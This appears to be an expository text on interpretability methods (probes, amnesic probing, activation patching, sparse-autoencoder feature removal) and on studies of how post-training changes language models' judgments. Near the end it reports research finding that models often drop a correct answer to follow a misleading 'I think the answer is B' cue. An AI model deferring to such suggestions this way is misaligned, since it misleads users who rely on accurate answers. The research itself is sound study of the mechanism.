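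A successful probe shows that information about the ruler is available to later layers, but they may not use it. For example, a layer might have only two activations, h₁ for how suspicious the lesion looks and h₂ for whether a ruler is present, in a network whose answer is h₁. The probe would detect rulers perfectly from h₂, even though the answer doesn't depend on h₂.

A flexible probe can also learn the task itself, in which case its success reveals little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its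 tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it could have memorised most of what it got right. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

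*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the task requires only memorising. A better control may be one that keeps any shortcut the probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To give the controls the same advantage, the labels were shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. In the ruler case, an auditor could shuffle the ruler labels among photographs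 from the same hospital. A probe that did no better than this control would probably be recognising the hospital.

### Removing a property

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by deleting that property from the activations and seeing how the answers change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

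| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
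| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

With no information removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Probes could find the start and end of a phrase fairly well, but deleting this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt the predictions, though six properties are too few to establish much.

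The result for grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. BERT has 768 activations per word at this layer, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. The results for parts of speech are more convincing because the gap between targeted and random removal is much larger.

Correlated cues can mislead the auditor here too. In the network whose answer is simply h₁, suppose the ruler and a suspicious appearance correlate at 0.95. The procedure first removes h₂. A new probe can still predict the ruler from h₁, so the procedure removes h₁ as well, which destroys the answer. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the network had used the ruler. Elazar and colleagues' second control gives the deleted property back to the network and retrains its last layers. If performance recovers, they take the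 loss of that property to be enough to explain the damage. This control wouldn't catch the mistake, because the ruler predicts the lesion's appearance so well that performance would mostly recover. Training the probes on pairs of photographs that differ only in the ruler would avoid the problem.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses such pairs. The auditor runs the network on a photograph without a ruler and stores the activations. The auditor then runs it on the same photograph with a ruler pasted in, but replaces the activations in one part of the network with the stored ones. If the answer returns to what it was without the ruler, that part carried the ruler's effect. Comparing the two unpatched answers shows whether the ruler matters, and patching shows where in the network it matters. Similar interventions can test whether the answer depends on the information a probe reads.

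A network sometimes represents information that its answers don't use. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) studied models that compare images. On synthetic squiggles, a probe found the right match more often than the models' own answers did, by 15 to 25 percentage points in five of six models. The researchers then edited the activations along the directions the probe used, and concluded that the models' output did not depend on the answer the probe was detecting. On real images, the gap was only a few points.

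### Deleting an unintended cue

An auditor who can find the activations that carry a shortcut may be able to switch them off without retraining the whole network. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a method for this called SHIFT. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning.

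The test case was a classifier that reads short professional biographies and names the person's profession. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls the training set "ambiguous" because every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so gender and profession predict the label equally well. The balanced test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

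In SHIFT, a person inspects the features that affect the classifier's answers, decides which have nothing to do with the task, and sets those to zero. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, such as ones that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. Removing them worked as well as removing the 55 features with the largest measured effect on the classifier's use of gender, a group the researchers could identify only with the balanced set.

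Regression on the ambiguous biographies couldn't have separated the two cues, because they always varied together. SHIFT can separate them because the underlying language model learned from much more varied text, and because a person judges which features belong to the task. SHIFT is therefore promising for rulers, provided that the network has separate features for them. A feature that responded to "ruler beside a suspicious lesion" would be harder to classify.

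Later work mostly uses the task to test autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person with a language model, or with a probe trained to detect the unintended cue. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark based on this idea, in which a high score means removing the unintended cue did little damage to the intended one. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies the method with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, but chooses features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. An auditor with a balanced, labelled set already knows what the shortcut is and could retrain the network on that set, so the versions that need only a judgment of relevance are more useful for finding unknown shortcuts.

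### Two lenses in series

The methods above examine the inside of a network without estimating how much each cue influences its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) combines probes and patching with the lens model to study language models, although not every analysis covers every model. The paper splits the right half of Brunswik's lens into two lenses in series. In the first, called encoding, the model turns the cues in a text into activations, and in the second, called readout, it turns those activations into an answer. A judge can fail at encoding by not registering a valid cue, or at readout by ignoring or misreading a cue it has registered.

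Laubrock studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families. A base model has only learned to continue text. The developers also publish post-trained versions, which are trained further to act as assistants. All are open-weight, so researchers can download them and record or change their activations.

The models made three kinds of judgment:

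- whether a person or an AI had written a German text: 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries
- whether a statement was true, including negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China"
- whether a hotel review was genuine, with 800 reviews by guests and 800 by paid writers who had never stayed at the hotel

Laubrock measured each answer by how much more probable the model found one answer word than the other, and scored how well these preferences separated the two kinds of text with d′, a measure from signal detection theory:

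d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and 2 to an AUC of 0.92. A negative d′ means that the judge tends to rank the cases in the wrong order.

For authorship, probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers mostly scored near zero and often below it, with the post-trained Qwen3 scoring −1.01 on the newspaper segments. With the same prompt, the post-trained version did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change across model families was −0.34. The prompt's wording mattered a good deal, since only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings that Laubrock tried.

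The probes show that ordinary cues in the text remained in the activations, where a newly trained classifier could use them. They don't show that the models had already identified which text was AI-written. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, higher than the typical probe.

### How the answers weighed the cues

For the reviews, Laubrock coded 15 cues, such as length, spatial details and first-person pronouns. Together they predicted moderately well which reviews were genuine, with an environmental predictability (Rₑ) of 0.56. The probes' matching (G) was between 0.97 and 0.99 in four models, including their post-trained versions. These high values were expected because the probes had learned from the true labels. They show that the models contained information about the cues, but a probe's high G is not evidence of how the model itself judges the reviews.

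The matching of the models' answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. After post-training, the models treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although this cue had a validity of only 0.03. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue at −0.33, which tended to be more common in fake reviews. The probes had a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, while the models' answers had a d′ of 0.00 to 0.86 across all six model families.

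Post-training worsened the matching in Gemma 3 4B, where G fell from 0.83 to 0.26 and d′ from 0.45 to 0.08. It improved the matching in Qwen3, where G rose from 0.17 to 0.53 and d′ from 0.06 to 0.50.

A list of cues can also miss part of what a model's judgments depend on, as with Gemma's original G of 0.83. The base models tended to judge positive reviews as genuine and negative ones as fake, and this accounted for 41–90% of the variation in their judgments. This tendency didn't help them identify fake reviews, because half of the genuine reviews and half of the fake ones were positive. G left it out because Laubrock had measured the 15 cues relative to the average for reviews of the same sentiment. Post-training largely removed the tendency in all but one model family.

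On the chats, most post-trained models' answers had negative matching. With 34 text properties as cues, cross-validated G was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −0.61 for Qwen3 and −0.57 for Apertus after its first stage of post-training. These models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. In this collection, however, the students' messages had more adjectives and long words, while the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs and a more varied vocabulary. OLMo 2 was the exception, with a G of +0.37. Qwen3 already had a G of −0.53 before post-training, so post-training can't fully explain the negative matching.

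Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate. This is plausible but untested. The weights are also uncertain, because the cues overlap and only 61 of the 300 messages were by people, fewer than two per cue. Rₑ fell from 0.56 to 0.40 under cross-validation, a sign of overfitting. The analysis is also correlational, so it can't show that long words themselves changed the answers.

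### A misplaced threshold

A model with good probes may answer poorly because its scores are biased toward one answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUC of 0.887, so the probe's result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it first appears. The difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it always favored "yes", and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold between the two answers.

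Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without retraining the model or looking inside it. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the model's own scores shrank to 0.008. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) had similarly attributed much of the advantage of probes in older models to better calibration.

Villuri and colleagues show why a probe needs to be compared with the model's answer probabilities, and not only with its yes-or-no answers.

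A misplaced threshold doesn't explain the negative d′ values that Laubrock found, though, because moving a threshold shifts every case equally and can't reverse their order. Villuri and colleagues also found a reversal. When they asked a 4-billion-parameter model to answer "A" or "B" instead of "yes" or "no", the AUC of its scores fell as low as 0.03, meaning that the scores ranked the cases in almost exactly the wrong order, which no threshold could correct.

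Both faults can occur on the same texts. In a pilot study, Laubrock gave the chat messages to four commercial models, and none of them labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still separated the AI messages from the others fairly well, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, which looks like a misplaced threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's AUCs were 0.20 to 0.34, which looks like reversed use of the cues. The difference between the two models also suggests that the reversals in the main study may be weaker in larger models.

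*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) measures the two kinds of loss separately. The first is the improvement from fitting a better decision rule to the model's own answer scores, and the second is the further improvement from using a probe. On one collection of recordings, the first was 0.197 and the second 0.060 for Qwen2-Audio, but for Phi-4-MM they were 0.075 and 0.368. An auditor therefore can't assume that either kind of loss is usually the larger one.

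Laubrock also tried to move the threshold by telling the models that 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. For an ideal judge, this change would raise the log-odds of "AI" by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 2.77

for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40. In five of the six post-trained models they rose by more than the ideal amount, from 3.67 to 10.93. Some of this is because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general, but it also suggests that a sentence in the prompt can become a heavily weighted cue.

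### Where post-training changed the judgment

Laubrock swapped activations between the base model and a post-trained version of it to find where the change in the authorship judgments arose. OLMo 2 and Apertus were suitable because their developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training. For the textbook summaries, nearly all the decline occurred in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

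A language model computes activations for every word in the prompt, and each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. When the question comes after the text, information about the text has to reach the answer through the positions after the text. The base version of Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 on the summaries, and the fine-tuned version had −0.04. Halfway through the network, replacing the base model's activations for the text with the fine-tuned model's changed nothing, but replacing those for the question and answer cue lowered d′ to −0.42. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's activations for the question and answer cue raised its d′ to 0.41.

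By this depth, the difference lay in how the model used the text when processing the question. The result was less clear in earlier layers. In Apertus, the text's activations carried 22–46% of the difference in layers 2 to 12, so fine-tuning had also changed how the model encoded the text. The patched model's −0.42 was also worse than either original model's result, so patching can produce effects of its own.

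Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, where it improved the answers. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the answers of base Apertus had a d′ of −0.88 and those of base OLMo 2 only 0.80. Fine-tuning raised d′ to 4.54, the highest possible value, in Apertus and to 3.36 in OLMo 2.

A further probe suggests what had gone wrong. Laubrock trained it on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones, where it ranked true and false statements in the wrong order in both base models. It was apparently detecting whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". That rule is a shortcut because it works perfectly on simple statements but fails on negated ones. Laubrock didn't test whether the models' answers followed it statement by statement.

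The repair occurred in different places in the two models. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone accounted for 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had mostly changed how the model encoded negation. In Apertus, the statement's activations never accounted for more than 23%, while the activations after the statement accounted for 96% at layer 10. Two lenses are useful for describing these models, but the boundary between them isn't fixed, and a change in a model's answers can come from either.

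### Two thousand labels

The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training helped with one judgment and harmed another. Laubrock searched the data for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples explain the difference, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some versions, added 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles. The labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype, with the more formal articles labeled as AI.

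| d′ of the answers | No judgments added | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Training on about 2,000 correct labels made the model excellent at judging news, and it also improved on textbook summaries and on articles by a different AI. The same training made it worse than guessing on the chats. Training on an unrelated task, classifying articles as politics, business or society, had neither effect.

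The labels were correct, so the error came from a mismatch between the training and target environments. Features that marked AI writing in the news tended to mark human writing in the chats. Laubrock tested this by training a probe on the base model's representations of the news articles, before any fine-tuning, and applying it to the chats. The probe also tended to rank AI and human writing in the wrong order, with a d′ of −0.44. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but at 0.04 with the answers of models trained on random labels.

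A word-frequency classifier trained on the same news correlated with the answers at only 0.32, so the fine-tuned models seem to have followed features that the base model already represented. A probe trained on chats could still detect their authorship from the fine-tuned models, with a d′ of 1.32, so an auditor who ran only that probe would not have discovered that the answers were wrong.

This suggests a way to predict some shortcuts. Before fine-tuning, an auditor could train a probe on the labelled archive, apply it to cases from the clinic, and look for the ones it gets wrong. One experiment on one model is weak evidence for this, and Laubrock already knew that the chats came out reversed before running the comparison with individual answers.

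The training study also doesn't explain the original decline. OLMo 2's developers used about 940,000 conversations and updated the whole model, whereas Laubrock used 20,000 and a lighter method. Laubrock's version with no added judgments stayed close to the base model, and which part of the original data caused the decline is still unknown. The authorship texts are private, so other researchers can't repeat those tests exactly, but they can repeat the main analyses of negated statements.

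### Cues that post-training amplifies

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, also found that post-training changed how a model used something already present in the base model. They studied cues in the prompt that point to a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B" in a multiple-choice question. Such a cue provides no real evidence, but models often drop a correct answer to follow it.

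They traced the effect to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the prompt to another. In three of five models, replacing eight heads' activations with those from the prompt without the cue reversed 69–92% of the answers that the cue had switched, pooled over four kinds of misleading cue. Doing the same with eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

Most base models already followed the cues in plain text. Copying the base model's weights for these heads into the post-trained model barely changed its behaviour, so post-training hadn't created the mechanism in them. But fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, was enough to make it follow cues in a chat. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six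 middle layers between the models from before and after reinforcement learning. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other model's level.

These results come mainly from multiple-choice questions, and the tests across training stages cover only two model families. Still, the results suggest that a developer can strengthen a shortcut with training data that contains no example of it, so searching the data for the cue wouldn't always reveal the risk.

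Weakening the mechanism also makes correct suggestions less helpful. In Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues cut the attention to "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal level. This removed 75% of the wrong answers that the cue had added, and 76% of the accuracy that it had added when the suggested answer was correct.
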